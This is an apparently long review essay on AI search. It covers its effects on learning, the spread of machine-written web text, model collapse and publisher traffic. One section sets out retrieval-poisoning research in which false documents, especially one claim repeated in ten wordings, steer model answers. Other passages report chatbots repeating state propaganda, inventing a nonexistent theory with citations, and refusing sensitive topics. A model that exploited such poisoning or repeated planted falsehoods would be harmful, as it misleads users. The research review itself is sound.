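Surprisingly, both groups of participants gave almost the same ratings, about 4 out of 5, for their satisfaction with Google, the quality of its information and the ease of finding it. If overviews save people much effort, one would expect people to be less satisfied without them. Overviews may save only a few seconds on a typical query, or people may have forgotten the savings when they fill in a survey two weeks later. Agarwal and Sen didn't measure whether anyone ended up better informed.

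A third group of 295 had to use AI Mode for every search, and its ratings were close to 3. Many of these participants left the study or installed other extensions to escape AI Mode, so the ratings come from the more tolerant ones. Stephanie Wang, Jeffrey Gleason and colleagues found similar results in a separate experiment with 1,100 people. Lazuk (2026) reports in *Examining New Research, "AI in Search Reduces Publisher Referrals"* that AI Mode lowered people's trust, satisfaction and sense of agency. Participants complained about seeing fewer sources and having trouble reaching particular websites. Use of rival search engines rose by 11.2 percentage points.

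This is the best support so far for Shah and Bender's claim about agency. But people in the experiments had to use AI Mode for every search, including searches for a website they already had in mind, where a paragraph of text gets in the way. People who choose AI Mode for a complicated question would probably give it higher ratings.

### Do people learn less?

The strongest evidence for the critics comes from *Experimental Evidence of the Effects of Large Language Models Versus Web Search* (Melumad and Yun, 2025), which reports seven experiments with a total of 10,462 participants. People researched a subject, such as how to plant a vegetable garden, with either a language model or an ordinary web search, and then wrote advice for someone else. Those who had used the model reported shallower knowledge. In one experiment, 1,501 people rated the advice without knowing how the writers had researched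 it. According to infoDOCKET (2025), they found the advice written after using a model less helpful, less informative and less trustworthy, and were less willing to follow it.

The model's mistakes can't explain this, because the difference remained when both groups got the same core facts. Melumad and Yun attribute it to the format. People given a list of links have to find sources and fit them together, which is the friction the critics want to keep, and people given a summary skip that work.

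Melumad's claim that summaries were less educational "in virtually all the ways that matter" goes too far, because the advice participants wrote depended on their effort as well as their knowledge. PsyPost notes that they were paid however good their advice was and often had little personal interest in the subject. Someone about to dig up the lawn might ask the model many more questions. Still, *More polished, not necessarily more learned* describes a similar pattern in another experiment, in which people who did online research with ChatGPT reported less mental effort, but people who used a search engine engaged with the material in more depth.

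Studies of political knowledge have found no such difference. In *Conversational AI increases political knowledge as effectively as self-directed internet search* (2025), Luettgau, Kirk and colleagues, most of them at the UK AI Security Institute, asked 1,147 British adults how far they agreed with true and false statements about climate change, immigration, criminal justice and COVID-19. Each participant then researched two of the four subjects, using either a chatbot (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 or Mistral) or an internet search, and rated the statements again. Both groups came to believe more of the true statements and fewer of the false ones, by almost the same amount. The chatbot group took 17.9 minutes on average, and the search group took 19.8.

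In Luettgau and colleagues' statistical model, doing research improved people's ability to tell true from false by 0.26 units. Using a chatbot instead of search added 0.02, with a 95% range from −0.09 to 0.13. Chatbots could therefore have been about a third less effective than search or about half more effective, so the experiment rules out a very large disadvantage for chatbots but not a moderate one. Luettgau and colleagues also note that the 95% range extends past both ends of the range they had decided in advance to treat as negligible. To show that chatbots and search are equivalent, the 95% range would normally have to fit inside the negligible one.

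In *AI chatbots and political learning*, Taylor and Richey assigned people in two nationally representative American samples to ChatGPT, Google or no help. They asked one sample about crime rates and the other about vaccine safety. The ChatGPT users learned more than people with no help and about as much as the Google users, but they understood the material somewhat better than the Google users did.

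These results conflict less than they seem to. Judging whether a particular statement is true resembles what Marchionini called lookup, and Shah and Bender had conceded that conversation can work well for lookup. Explaining to someone how to grow vegetables, by contrast, requires learning. The British experiment also had little friction to remove, since the search group spent only two minutes longer on the task. If people learn through effort, a 10% difference in effort shouldn't much affect what they learn. So the British result is only weak evidence against the claim that removing friction harms learning.

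Evidence from schools and universities challenges that general claim more seriously. *The calculator analogy* summarizes four large meta-analyses from 2025 that all link the use of language models to better achievement, with moderate to large effects. Students in such studies often use a model as a tutor rather than as a search engine, and much depends on the teaching around it. But the results show that people can learn a lot with a system that makes things easier. Sifting through links may help with only some kinds of learning.

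On the available evidence, links are better for learning how to do something, and neither design is better for learning which of a set of statements are true. It is mostly unknown whether people retain what they learn. Luettgau and colleagues tested participants as soon as they finished researching, and the participants may have forgotten what they learned within a month.

### What people choose to see

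The critics also worry that people who talk to a machine will only find what they already believe. In *Generative Echo Chamber?* (2024), Nikhil Sharma, Vera Liao and Ziang Xiao tested for selective exposure, the habit of seeking out information that agrees with one's views. Participants researched a controversial subject with either a conventional search engine or a conversational system based on a language model. Those who used the conversational system asked more one-sided questions. In a second experiment, the researchers built opinions into the system, and the bias grew when those opinions matched the user's.

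One-sided questions don't necessarily lead to false beliefs. In another experiment with 1,711 people, Luettgau and colleagues instructed GPT-4o to support whatever the user already believed, or to argue for a randomly chosen side. Neither version affected people's beliefs in true and false statements differently from ordinary GPT-4o. The sessions were short, however, and a chatbot that flatters someone every day for a year might have a larger effect.

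A much larger experiment found that AI answers broadened what people saw. *Breaking News Out of the Filter Bubble* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2026) analyzed searches by 37,561 readers of The Washington Post's website in October and November 2024. All searched the same archive, but 10,922 also got an AI answer above the results, citing up to five articles. The average number of topics each reader came across, adjusted for how evenly the reading was spread, rose from 4.6 to 5.6. Readers also had more in common, because their exposure to the most widely read topics rose by 69%.

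These figures count every answer that appeared on the screen as if the reader had taken it in. By that measure, people consumed 82% more information while spending only 13% more time on the site. The answers may have been very efficient, but many readers may have skimmed or ignored them. When Lee and colleagues counted only the articles that people opened, the range of topics each person read about did not differ significantly with and without AI answers. The share of readers who came across any of the most widely read topics was 35.1% with AI answers and 36.9% without.

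The two experiments don't contradict each other, because they measured different things. A reader can see five topics instead of four and still ask a loaded question about each. The Post's system also drew only on the newspaper's own reporting, so it is a poor test of whether AI search leads people to dubious sources.

### The people the critics worried about

Nearly all the participants in these experiments were adults comfortable with computers, quite unlike the people Shah and Bender had asked about. Spatharioti and colleagues required participants to have at least 2,500 approved jobs on Mechanical Turk, and Agarwal and Sen excluded anyone who had browsed on fewer than ten of the previous 20 days.

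No experiment appears to have compared AI search with links among children, whether they type or speak their searches, or among people who have to search in a language they don't read well. For people with low literacy, the closest experiment is the 2016 trial of a conversational agent that guided searches but didn't write answers the way a language model does.

Education and age may affect how people respond to AI search. Li and Aral found that people without a college degree trusted AI-labeled text less than graduates did, but that adding links, valid or not, raised their trust more than it raised graduates' trust. If AI search products display links beside every paragraph, that caution may not protect them for long. In the experiment by Agarwal and Sen, AI Overviews reduced visits to websites more among people over 37 than among younger people. Neither result shows that these groups believe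 more false answers.

More is known about people searching outside their own field. None of the participants in the Oxford trial were doctors, and having a model gave them no advantage. But voters who knew little to begin with found it easier to get information with BallotBot. The difference may be that the voters had set questions to answer, while the Oxford participants had to work out for themselves which symptoms to mention.

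### Which results will last?

Developers have since replaced most of the models in these experiments. How much this matters depends on whether a result came from the model's mistakes or from how people read.

| Experiment | What wrote the answers | Would a better model change the result? |
|---|---|---|
| Spatharioti and colleagues | GPT-3.5 and GPT-3, from memory | Yes, because fewer answers would be wrong |
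| Bean and colleagues | GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Command R+ | Perhaps, if it asked for the missing details |
| Luettgau and colleagues | GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Mistral, without web search | Perhaps, since current facts would be easier to find |
| Li and Aral | Saved AI Overviews | Probably not, because people reacted to the links and labels |
| Melumad and Yun | Language models, with the core facts held equal in some comparisons | Probably not, because a better summary is still a summary |
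| Agarwal and Sen | Google's live results in early 2026 | Uncertain, and Google has since rebuilt the page |

The comparison group is changing too, because most search engines now show their own AI summaries, as Luettgau and colleagues acknowledge. A study that assigns people to "internet search" may therefore be comparing one machine-written answer with another. Future experiments will have to remove the summaries, as Agarwal and Sen did.

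Bender's warning that a system right 95% of the time may be more dangerous than one right half the time depends on people catching many of the worse system's errors. After four choices on which the tool had usually been right, participants in the first SUV experiment caught none of its errors. Nobody has tested her comparison by repeating the experiment with a tool that is wrong half the time. But if people already believe nearly everything such a tool tells them, a more accurate model can hardly make them more gullible. Cutting the error rate from 9% to 1% would then prevent eight out of every nine false beliefs.

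## How does machine-written text spread through the web and back into answers?

A false answer in a chat window misleads only the person who asked for it. But if someone publishes it, a search system may find it and show it to other people, perhaps with a link that makes it look well sourced. Shah and Bender use the word "pollution" for the spread of synthetic or false material through the web until reliable sources are harder to find and trust.

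### What the critics mean by pollution

*Envisioning Information Access Systems* compares synthetic text and images to a toxic spill that can flow down a river into its estuary. In one of its examples, Bender saw a picture of a cute baby peacock on August 4, 2023, in a Facebook group called NATIONAL GEOGRAPHIC, which is unrelated to the magazine, and shared it. Two friends told her it was fake, so she took it down. The next day she looked up what baby peacocks look like, and Google's image search prominently displayed the same fake and others like it.

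That same week, the author Jane Friedman reported that someone had uploaded books, probably written with AI, to Amazon under her name. The books then appeared on her profile on Goodreads, a book review site. The companies fixed this, probably because she had a large following. She objected that authors can't be expected to keep watch for fake books and get each one removed.

Stack Overflow, a site where programmers answer each other's questions, had this problem on a larger scale. It banned answers written by ChatGPT within days of the chatbot's release. These answers took seconds to produce and usually looked good, but it often took an expert to read them carefully and find the errors. Users posted thousands of them, more than the volunteers who check answers could handle. The company later reversed the ban, the volunteer moderators went on strike, and negotiations restored a fairly strict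 policy.

The ecosystem metaphor fits these cases because whoever posts the text benefits while other people clean up, as when a factory discharges waste into a river. Sites also copy from one another, so a problem on Amazon becomes a problem on Goodreads.

The pollution metaphor is misleading in other ways. A toxin is harmful wherever it goes, but a machine-written page may be accurate and useful, so the amount of machine-written text on the web doesn't measure the harm. Copying a false claim also doesn't make it less false, whereas a spill gets weaker as it spreads. And people pollute the web without machines too. An American teenager who didn't speak Scots wrote or edited almost half of the Scots Wikipedia, and language software trained on those pages is likely to produce more bad Scots.

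### How the loop works

For an error to get from one answer into another, several things have to happen:

1. A model writes a text that contains an error.
2. Someone publishes the text on a website.
3. A crawler copies the page, and a search engine adds it to its index.
4. For a matching query, the ranking software selects the page.
5. A model writes an answer based on the page and cites it. Someone may then publish that answer too.

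*Search engines post-ChatGPT* (Memon and West, 2024) uses the phrase "a dream within a dream" for machine-written text that ends up in later answers. Memon and West asked two AI search tools, Perplexity and Arc, about "Jevin's theory of social echoes", which doesn't exist. Both explained the theory confidently and supplied citations. If someone had posted either explanation, the next person to search for the theory could have found a page about it. Google's index already contained at least one answer written by a chatbot, Quora's Poe. Memon and West quote the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, who said that a language model is always dreaming and a search engine never is. This is no longer true once the search engine's index includes text that a model made up.

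A small calculation shows how the machine-written share of an index can grow. Let sₜ be that share in year t, r the share of pages that new ones replace each year, and g the machine-written share of the new pages. Then

sₜ₊₁ = (1 − r) × sₜ + r × g

Suppose 10% of a search index is machine-written, new pages replace a fifth of the index each year, and half of the new pages are machine-written. After one year, the machine-written share is 0.8 × 10% + 0.2 × 50% = 18%. It keeps rising for many years and levels off at 50%, even though the mix of new pages stays the same.

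So far nothing in the calculation feeds back. To add feedback, suppose that people write less as machine text crowds them out, so that g = 0.46 + 0.4 × sₜ. New pages are still half machine-written at the start, but that proportion now grows with the index. All these numbers are invented:

| Year | Machine-written share, no feedback | With feedback |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 10% |
| 1 | 18% | 18% |
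| 5 | 37% | 41% |
| 10 | 46% | 58% |
| Long run | 50% | 77% |

What users see also depends on the ranking software. If it selects a machine-written page w times as readily as a human-written one, the machine-written share of the selected pages is

c = w × s / (w × s + 1 − s)

When a quarter of the index is machine-written, 25% of the pages that a neutral ranker (w = 1) selects are machine-written. That share rises to 40% when w = 2 and falls to 14% when w = 0.5. A preference in the ranking software can therefore matter as much as several years of growth in the index.

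### How much of the web is machine-written?

The best estimate of how much of the web contains AI-generated text comes from *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (Visokay, Pan and colleagues, 2026). The researchers sampled 5.1 million pages from January 2019 to August 2026 snapshots of Common Crawl, an open web archive that AI developers use for training. The share of pages containing text that a model had written or edited rose from close to zero before 2022 to about 24% by the end of that period.

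Programs that detect machine-written text make mistakes in both directions, and the group corrected for this. In a simplified version of the correction, a detector catches a share a of machine-written pages and wrongly flags a share b of human-written ones. If it flags a share f of all pages, the true share is

s = (f − b) / (a − b)

As an invented example, if a detector flags 80% of machine-written pages (a) and 5% of human-written pages (b), and it flags 25% of all pages, then about 27% of them are machine-written. The group estimated b mainly from pages archived before 2022, when almost every flag must have been a false alarm, and a from collections of text known to be machine-written.

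The 24% figure is less certain than its narrow error range (22.9% to 24.4%) suggests. One of the two detectors did barely better than chance on these pages, so the estimate depends mostly on the other, Pangram. The figure also includes pages that a person wrote and a model only edited, which most people don't have in mind when they hear about a polluted web.

Machine-written text is also spread unevenly across the web. Visokay and colleagues ranked sites by how many other well-connected sites link to them. On the most central sites, such as WordPress.org and the Internet Archive, 11.6% of pages contained machine-written text, compared with 27.5% on the least central, which include personal sites and those of hair salons and dog walkers. The share was 29.5% on .com addresses but only about 6% on .gov and .edu. It was 32.8% for pages only in English and 17.0% for pages with no English. Since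 search engines tend to favor sites that others link to, the share of machine-written text people come across is probably lower than the overall average.

Growth has sped up, from 4.6 percentage points a year between early 2023 and early 2025 to 8.1 since then. The marketing firm Graphite found that the machine-written share of newly published English articles stayed about level from early 2025 to early 2026. Both can be true, because new pages with a level machine-written share can still raise the share in an older index. But that growth would slow over time, as it does in the table's no-feedback column. The machine-written share of new or revised pages was therefore probably still rising outside the articles Graphite counted, unless pages were being replaced faster.

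### Do search systems prefer machine-written pages?

In *Neural Retrievers are Biased Towards LLM-Generated Content* (2024), Sunhao Dai and colleagues tested in the laboratory whether search systems favor machine-written text. They had language models rewrite human-written passages without changing the meaning, mixed the two versions together and ran searches. Systems that compare texts by their vectors tended to rank the machine-written version higher, while systems that match words did not. Members of the group later linked this preference to how predictable machine-written text is, because the neural networks that compute the vectors seem to score predictable text higher.

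A commercial search engine also considers links, clicks and the reputation of the site, any of which could outweigh this preference. *Synthetic Sources?* (Allaham and Diakopoulos, 2026) provides the most relevant evidence on live systems. It reports an audit that put 712 questions about politics, health and the environment to ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. The answers cited 26,266 pages, and Pangram classified about 16% of the 19,154 pages with downloadable text as machine-written. The share was 27.8% for Copilot, 14.7% for Gemini, 9.4% for Perplexity and 7.3% for ChatGPT, so the design of the product makes a large difference.

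Most of these machine-written pages came from obscure sites, and the 25 most-cited sites, led by Wikipedia, supplied only 2.9% of them. But 28 came from a single site, factually.co, which calls itself an "AI-powered research tool" and tells visitors that it isn't perfect. When a chatbot cites one of its pages, a user who clicks on the link to check the answer finds more machine-written text. Other machine-written pages came from the US National Institutes of Health's archive of medical papers, and those may be sound.

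Machine-written pages made up a smaller share of these tools' citations than of the web, which suggests that the tools don't strongly prefer them. The questions were in English, so the fairest comparison for the 16% of citations is the 32.8% that Visokay and colleagues found for English-only pages. With these figures, the formula above gives w ≈ 0.4, which means that the tools selected machine-written pages less than half as readily as others. However, Pangram may have missed some pages, since it failed to flag 31% of 105 articles from sites that journalists had identified as machine-written. Correcting for that raises the 16% to about 23%, and w to about 0.6.

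This comparison is rough, because the two studies used different versions of the detector and different cutoffs between human and machine text. It gives no sign that the preference found in the laboratory carries over to real products. It also doesn't show that these products are designed to avoid machine-written text, since they may simply favor well-known sites. AI Overviews don't just follow Google's ordinary ranking, as Xu and colleagues found that nearly 30% of the sites cited in them did not appear in the first page of results for the same query.

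### What false text does to the answers

Machine-written pages do most damage when they are false and a system relies on them. Pan and colleagues (2023), in *On the Risk of Misinformation Pollution with Large Language Models*, measured this damage by planting false documents in two collections, one of 21 million passages from Wikipedia and one of 3.3 million from news articles. They had GPT-3.5 write one document for each of about 3,000 questions, in four ways. In the mildest version, they asked for background on the question, so any errors were accidental. In the others, they asked the model to argue for a chosen false answer, change a true article to support it, or state it in ten different wordings.

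The table gives the percentage of Wikipedia questions that two of the systems answered correctly. One searched by comparing vectors and used a small model trained to read many passages at once. The other searched by matching words and used GPT-3.5 to write the answer.

| Documents added | Vector search, small model | Word search, GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 49.7% | 28.2% |
| Background with accidental errors | 47.4% | 28.3% |
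| Argument for a false answer | 42.3% | 22.6% |
| True article, altered | 42.8% | 19.2% |
| False answer in ten wordings | 30.5% | 3.5% |

The crudest method, repeating one claim, worked best. A person would quickly get suspicious of a page that makes the same claim ten times, but the software treated it as ten pieces of evidence. The often-quoted 87% drop from this study is the fall from 28.2% to 3.5%. Accidental errors hardly mattered for the Wikipedia questions, but they cut the number of correct answers about COVID-19 news by 15% to 39%. The researchers suggest that GPT-3.5 had retained less about the news, perhaps because its training relied heavily on Wikipedia.

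The planted passages made up no more than about 0.1% of either collection, but Pan and colleagues wrote a false document to match every question in the test. On the real web, most questions have no such page. The collections also had no equivalent of a site's reputation, and the models are now very old. The experiment shows that relevant false text gets retrieved and used in answers, not that search systems rank text higher because a machine wrote it.

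The defenses tested had mixed success. A detector trained on the same kind of false documents identified them very well, but one trained on other machine-written text did little better than guessing. Warning GPT-3.5 that some passages might be misleading helped in one case and hurt in another. Giving the model more passages made almost no difference. The most reliable method was to split the passages into groups, answer the question from each group separately and take a vote. This increased the number of correct answers by 11% to 23%, but it required running the model several times for each question.

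Later experiments confirmed the weakness. In *PoisonedRAG* (2024), Wei Zou and colleagues planted five texts for each target question in a collection of millions, and models then gave the researchers' chosen answer about 90% of the time. These attacks were also aimed at particular questions, so they show what a determined attacker could do but not what happens to ordinary users.

### Model collapse

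Machine-written text can also get back into answers through training, because developers train new models on text from the web. In a 2024 paper in *Nature*, Ilia Shumailov and colleagues trained a model on human-written text, a second on the first one's output, a third on the second's, and so on. The text got worse with each generation and eventually turned into nonsense, an effect they called model collapse.

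It begins with the loss of rare information. Suppose a collection has 1,000 statements and one of them is about an obscure village. A model learns the collection perfectly and writes 1,000 new statements, each with a 1 in 1,000 chance of being about the village. The chance that none of them is about it is

0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37

A model trained only on the new statements would then contain no information about the village, and neither would any of its successors. After five generations, about 73% of the facts that started with a single mention would be gone. A fact that made up a tenth of the original collection would almost certainly survive. Models already make most of their mistakes on rare facts, and collapse would add to those mistakes.

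But this happens only if each generation's text replaces everything that came before. If developers keep the original 1,000 statements and add the new ones, the village is always in the collection, though it may be a smaller part of it. Matthias Gerstgrasser and colleagues worked this out for a simple statistical model in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024). When synthetic data replace the old data, the error grows in proportion to the number of generations. When synthetic data are added to the old data, the error never exceeds

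1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + 1/16 + … = π²/6 ≈ 1.64

times its original size. The terms shrink because each new batch is a smaller part of the growing collection. Their experiments with language models also showed no collapse when the data accumulated. Even Shumailov's group found that the damage was minor if they kept a tenth of the human-written text in each round.

The web is much closer to the second case, since old pages remain in archives such as Common Crawl and developers can choose what to train on. Models also became far more capable while machine-written text grew to about a quarter of the web. So the reply is convincing about total collapse, but less reassuring about new information, because text saved from 2019 contains nothing about a law passed in 2026. To cover new information, developers still need people to keep writing and a way to tell which pages those people wrote. Fixing the training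 data also does nothing about retrieval, where a false page can affect answers within hours without any training.

### Planted propaganda

Some people want their text to end up in AI answers. John Mark Dougan, a former Florida deputy sheriff who fled to Moscow, set up websites that looked like American local newspapers and published invented stories. *Top 10 generative AI models mimic Russian disinformation claims* (Sadeghi, 2024) reports that leading chatbots repeated these stories in a third of their responses and cited the fake newspapers as authorities. In 2025, NewsGuard tested ten chatbots on claims from the Pravda network, a group of Moscow-based sites that floods search results and crawlers with pro-Kremlin articles. *Sobering Study Uncovers Russian Propaganda in AI Chatbots* (The Daily Declaration, 2025) reports that the chatbots repeated the claims 33% of the time and that seven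 of the ten cited the network's articles.

Propaganda works best on subjects that few reliable outlets cover, where, as Lawfare points out, a handful of bad sources can have a large influence on a model's answer. The language of the question matters for the same reason. In *Chinese State-Sponsored Content Dominates the Mandarin Media Ecosystem* (Lin and Blachez, 2026), 11 AI tools repeated pro-China falsehoods 33% of the time when asked in Mandarin and 24% of the time when asked in English.

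Connecting chatbots to the web gave propagandists a quicker way to influence their answers, but it doesn't explain all of the rise in repeated falsehoods, from 18% of questions in NewsGuard's August 2024 audit to 35% in August 2025. According to beSpacific's *Chatbots Spread Falsehoods 35% of the Time*, the chatbots declined 31% of the questions in 2024 and none in 2025. They therefore repeated falsehoods in 18 of every 69 answers they gave in 2024, or 26%. If the questions they declined were no harder than the rest, about half of the increase came from answering every question.

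Refusals can also raise a chatbot's failure rate, even though they leave the user uninformed without repeating a false claim. NewsGuard found that Chinese chatbots failed to debunk pro-China claims 53% of the time, compared with 24% for Western ones. Lin and Blachez (2026), in *As Chinese AI Models Gain Popularity in the West*, attribute the gap mainly to the Chinese chatbots' refusal to discuss sensitive topics.

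### The NPR and NewsGuard test

None of these audits shows whether people would have done better with a search engine, but the American public radio network NPR and NewsGuard made that comparison in July 2026. According to NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), NewsGuard supplied 15 false stories that China, Iran, Russia or their allies had spread since December 2025. For each story, the researchers wrote a neutral question asking whether the event had happened and a leading question that assumed it had. One leading question was why Ukraine had bombed a historic monastery, when in fact Russia had shelled it.

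NPR's test used 30 questions on six chatbots with web access (ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot, Meta AI, Grok and Claude) and four search engines (Google, Bing, DuckDuckGo and Yandex). It produced 180 chatbot answers, 120 first pages of search results and 62 AI summaries (Abu-Fadel, 2026, *AI chatbots beat search engines at spotting foreign propaganda, NPR test finds*).

NPR's reporters checked whether each answer began by correcting the false story, analyzed the story or its sources accurately at any point, and reached the right conclusion. They classed an answer that did all three as a debunk, one that did none as a complete failure, and any other as muddled. A page of search results failed if its only relevant links repeated the false story uncritically.

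| | Responses | Failed to challenge the story | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbots | 180 | 12 | 6.7% |
| Search results | 120 | 18 | 15% |

The chatbots debunked the stories about three-quarters of the time. All six rejected the claim about the monastery, and Gemini identified it as Russian disinformation. The AI summaries also debunked most of the stories, but they did so less often than the chatbots and failed more often than the ordinary links. Among the summaries, Google's AI Overviews appeared for 27 of the 30 questions and were mostly right, while Bing's appeared for fewer than half and failed on most of those. DuckDuckGo's were in between.

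The chatbots' advantage over search engines is less certain than the headline figures suggest. Even if every response is treated as independent, the true gap could be anywhere from about 1 to 16 percentage points, and the responses weren't independent, because they all concerned the same 15 stories. One of the four search engines was Russian, which may make their average worse than that of the engines most Americans use.

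The comparison also leaves out the muddled answers, which made up roughly 18% of the total if chatbots debunked 75% of the stories and failed completely on 6.7%. Meta AI attributed a false claim about Ukrainian soldiers in France to the magazine Le Point, which had never reported it, and mentioned only in the sixth paragraph that it couldn't find official confirmation. Someone who stopped reading early would have been misled. But the standard for search results was lenient too, because a page passed if at least one relevant link didn't repeat the falsehood, even though the user might have clicked on a different one.

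Google objected that such questions are rare and that many of the "failed" answers still included useful context and links. Both points are fair, and the test doesn't measure how often ordinary searches return propaganda. It does suggest that a chatbot can draw on a bad source and still give a good answer. NPR found that the AI tools cited state-controlled and state-aligned media at about the same rate as the search engines linked to them, but the chatbots were more likely to challenge the story. ChatGPT, for instance, warned that the numbers for a petition against Taiwan's president seemed to come from Chinese state media. Sources still mattered, since Claude's failed answers cited state-aligned sites more often than its successful ones.

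Contrary to the spill metaphor, false text on the web doesn't always flow into answers, because a model can recognize a false page and say so, which a list of links can't do. But it often relies on people having already investigated the story. In research by Morgan Wack of the University of Zurich and others, which Abu-Fadel describes, models rejected 93% of false stories that at least one certified fact-checker had addressed, but only 76% of those that no one had checked.

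## What happens to the sites that the answers are drawn from?

Fact-checkers, like most people who publish on the web, have long relied on search engines to send them readers.

Under an informal arrangement, sites let search engines copy their pages for free, and the search engines sent visitors in return. Sadeddine and colleagues point out that publishers tolerated and even encouraged the copying because it increased their traffic. Communications of the ACM cites data from TollBit, a company that helps publishers charge AI companies for access. In the first quarter of 2025, Google's ordinary search supplied 85% of the visits that publishers got from other sites, and AI search engines supplied 0.04%.

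A language model's answer still depends on pages copied from the web, but it often leaves the reader with no reason to visit them. What a site loses depends on how it supports itself.

A site funded by advertising earns money each time someone loads a page, so its income falls as soon as its traffic does. *Impact of AI Search Summaries on Website Traffic* (Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan, 2026) puts display ad income at roughly $9 to $31 per thousand page views. At one page view per visit, a hobby site with 100,000 visits a month from Google would earn $900 to $3,100 from them. Losing 40% of those visits would reduce its income by $360 to $1,240 a month, which could determine whether its owner keeps it running.

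A newspaper funded by subscriptions earns little from a single visit. It hopes that some search visitors will return and eventually subscribe, so a drop in search visits hurts it later, when fewer people sign up. An answer can also reveal text from behind the paywall. In its lawsuit against OpenAI, the New York Times showed that ChatGPT could reproduce text from articles meant only for subscribers.

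Wikipedia could lose donors and editors if fewer people visit it, since both usually start out as readers. Sites run by volunteers have no sales to lose, though, and a volunteer may be glad that the information reaches people by any route.

Advertising supports most of the pages that AI Overviews draw on. Xu and colleagues found display ads on 50.6% of the 61,212 pages cited in their sample. They counted every page on Facebook, YouTube and similar sites as free of ads because they didn't download those pages. Without those pages, the share is 59%. The share was 60% for sport and 28% for health, where more sites rely on subscriptions or direct sales.

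### How many clicks do the summaries take away?

The best-known figures come from Pew Research Center's *Google users are less likely to click on links* (2025). An app recorded the web addresses that 900 American adults visited in March 2025, including 68,879 Google searches. Pew's researchers reran the searches in April to see which ones produced an AI Overview. They inferred what each person did after a search from the next address that person visited.

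People clicked on an ordinary result in 15% of visits to pages without an overview and in 8% of visits to pages with one. They opened a source cited in the overview in another 1% of visits, which brings the total for pages with an overview to 9%, 40% lower than the 15% for pages without one. People also ended their browsing session more often after seeing an overview, on 26% of pages compared with 16% of pages without one.

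This method has several problems. A search repeated in April may not show what the person saw in March, and Pew counted clicks only on the first three sources in each overview. Overviews also appear more often when the search is a question, and the person asking may want a quick fact and never have intended to click. Google said the study had "a flawed methodology and skewed queryset", according to PPC Land.

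The experiment by Agarwal and Sen avoids the problem of different queries because their browser extension hid the overviews from randomly chosen users. According to their revised figures from June 2026, people who could see an overview clicked on 0.37 outside links per search, compared with 0.62 for people whose overview was hidden. The overviews therefore reduced clicks by about 40% and raised the share of searches that led to no outside site from 54% to 73%. On searches that didn't trigger an overview, the two groups clicked about equally often.

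These results also suggest that Google's objection to Pew's queries matters less than it might seem. In the April draft of the paper, people with ordinary Google clicked 0.38 times per search when they saw an overview and 0.63 times when they didn't. This comparison, which is the kind Pew made, shows 40% fewer clicks with overviews. The randomized comparison in the same draft shows 38% fewer. At least for these users, the queries that triggered overviews would have led to about as many clicks as the others without the overviews.

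The two studies disagree much more about how often people click at all. In the experiment, about half of the searches without an overview led to an outside site, compared with 15% in Pew's study. Pew probably missed many clicks because it compared people's next visit with a results page collected weeks later. If it missed the same proportion on pages with and without an overview, its estimate of the relative difference would still be about right.

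Citations don't make up for the lost clicks. In an article for ProMarket, Agarwal and Sen report that links inside the overviews received about 8% of all clicks. More than 87% of overviews were at the top of the page, and hiding those raised clicks by 88%, mostly on the first few results. Hiding overviews lower on the page made no difference. But Google chooses where each overview appears, so the queries in the two groups may also have differed.

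The 40% figure applies only to searches that trigger an overview, which were 41% of the total. On average, the overviews therefore cost

0.41 × (0.62 − 0.37) ≈ 0.10

clicks per search. People with ordinary Google clicked 0.53 times per search, so without overviews they would have clicked about 0.63 times. The overall loss is 0.10/0.63, or about 16%. A site that answers travel or gardening questions could lose far more than that, while a bank whose customers type its name into Google may lose almost nothing. In the experiment, the effect was clear for searches for information, but not for searches for a particular site or for something to buy.

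This is the best estimate available, but it covers only two weeks of use by Americans on desktop Chrome. People on phones, where an overview can fill the screen, may click even less. The AI Mode group clicked only 0.36 times per search, but that figure is hard to interpret because many people dropped out of the group.

### What publishers see in their own traffic

Most other estimates compare clicks before and after overviews appeared, or between pages with and without them. PPC Land reports the figures from Ahrefs and Seer Interactive, two marketing firms. Xu and colleagues cite a survey by Digital Content Next, an association of large publishers.

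| Source of the figure | What it covers | Fall |
|---|---|---|
| Ahrefs, April 2025 | Clicks on top-ranked pages, from 300,000 search terms | 34.5% |
| Ahrefs, February 2026 | Clicks on top-ranked pages | 58% |
| Seer Interactive, November 2025 | Click rates for 42 clients on searches with overviews, June 2024 to September 2025 | 61% |
| Digital Content Next, mid-2025 | All visits from Google search over eight weeks, compared with a year earlier | 10% (median) |

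The first three figures describe affected searches, and the last describes a publisher's entire search traffic, so 10% and 61% measure different things. In mid-2025, overviews appeared on about 20% of queries. If each affected search lost 0.25 clicks, as in the experiment, the average loss would be 0.20 × 0.25 = 0.05 clicks per search, or about 8%, close to the publishers' 10%. The match may be partly coincidence, since Google's rankings and people's use of chatbots also changed over the year.

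These causes are hard to separate in Seer's data. Clicks on paid ads fell by 68% on the same searches, more than clicks on ordinary results did, yet in the experiment, hiding the overviews had no measurable effect on ad clicks. Something other than the overviews probably contributed to the fall in ad clicks, and it may have reduced clicks on ordinary results too.

Some sites have reported much larger losses. The music site Stereogum attributed the loss of 70% of its advertising revenue to AI Overviews, and the travel blog The Planet D closed after its traffic fell by 90%. That fall in traffic is more than double what the experiment would predict, even if every search that led to the blog triggered an overview. Overviews may take more clicks from sites on the blog's subject than from most others, or the blog may also have dropped in the search rankings.

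### Google's reply

Google denies that the web is in decline. Nick Fox, a vice president for Search, said in May 2025 that "from our point of view the web is thriving". His colleague Liz Reid described clicks people make after seeing an overview as "higher-quality clicks". In August 2025, Reid wrote that total clicks from Google to websites had stayed roughly stable over the previous year.

The claim about the total could be true even if overviews take away 16% of clicks. Searches would only have to grow by 19% to make up the difference, and Google says they are growing quickly. But a stable total doesn't help a publisher whose clicks have gone to Reddit or YouTube, and we can't infer from it how many clicks publishers would have received without the overviews. Google's argument would be stronger if overviews led people to search more. Agarwal and Sen found no difference in the number of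 searches between their groups, though two weeks may have been too short for such a habit to develop.

There is less support for the claim that overviews remove mainly worthless visits. If that were true, the extra clicks that people made without overviews should have been poor ones. Agarwal and Sen compared how often people in each group returned to Google with the back button, how often they left within ten seconds without doing anything, and how long they stayed. They found no meaningful difference. About 40% of the clicks in the group without overviews were extra, so if these had been ten percentage points more likely to end in a quick exit, the group's quick-exit rate would have been four points higher.

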